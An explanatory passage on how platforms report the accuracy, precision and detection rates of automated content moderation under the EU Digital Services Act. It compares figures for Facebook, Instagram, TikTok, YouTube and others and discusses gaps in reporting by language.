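Outsiders depend on the error rates that operators publish. Under Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), online services must report indicators of the accuracy and the possible error rate of their automated moderation. Article 42 requires very large platforms, which have at least 45 million users in the EU, to break down the accuracy figures by official EU language.

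For the first half of 2025, Meta reported an "automation overturn rate" of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. This is the share of automated actions that Meta had reversed by one month after the period ended. For ordinary Facebook posts, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. These rates are all higher than the overall figure, presumably because it covers more than ordinary posts. Meta calls the rate only "directionally" indicative, because not every reversal corrects an error and some errors are never reversed.

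Appeals have the same weakness, since many people whose posts a platform wrongly removes do not complain. During the same six months, Facebook removed 23.8 million ordinary posts in the EU. It received 2.25 million complaints about removals and restored 786,000 posts as a result. If all the restorations were corrections and every uncontested removal was right, about 3% of removals were mistakes. If uncontested removals were wrong as often as contested ones, the figure was about 35%. (Some complaints concerned earlier removals, so both figures are approximate.)

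In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy argues that regulators should have asked for precision, detection rates and prevalence instead of mainly counting removals and appeals. Platforms have since published more of these figures. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* introduced a common reporting template, and the first reports to use it cover the second half of 2025. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the overall figures for eight platforms.

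| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Detection rate | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
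| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |

The last column is a calculation from the other three. If a platform's figures all describe the same set of items, the share of those items that broke the rules is

(1 − accuracy) / (1 − detection rate + detection rate × (1 − precision)/precision)

The numerator is the error rate over all items, and the denominator is the number of errors for each violating item.

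In YouTube's reported figures, its automated systems were 98.9% accurate but caught almost none of the violations. Only about 1% of the items broke the rules, so a system that never flagged anything would have been just as accurate. YouTube reported separate figures for advertisements, with a detection rate above 99.9%.

TikTok's detection rate is far higher than Facebook's, but the two probably measure different things. About 96% of the items behind TikTok's figures broke the rules, so they can't be a random sample of uploads. They may be mostly videos that a system or a user had already flagged, in which case the 93.8% mostly leaves out violations that nobody noticed. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same decisions, because its precision and detection rate imply an accuracy of at least about 89%, which is higher than the accuracy it reports.

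Changes in definitions also make it hard to follow one platform over time. TikTok (2025) reported an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for its moderation in the first half of 2025, before the template applied, compared with 91.8% for the following six months. The change in reporting may explain much of that drop.

Even a high-precision classifier makes many mistakes when it removes millions of items. According to Social Media Today, TikTok removed about 112 million items in the second half of 2025, 93.8% of them without human review, and about 104 million in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically. At a precision of 97.6%, about 2.5 million of the automated removals in the second half of 2025 would have been wrong.

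The breakdown by language is still incomplete. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of content. A classifier that works badly in Maltese could therefore go unnoticed on most of these platforms.
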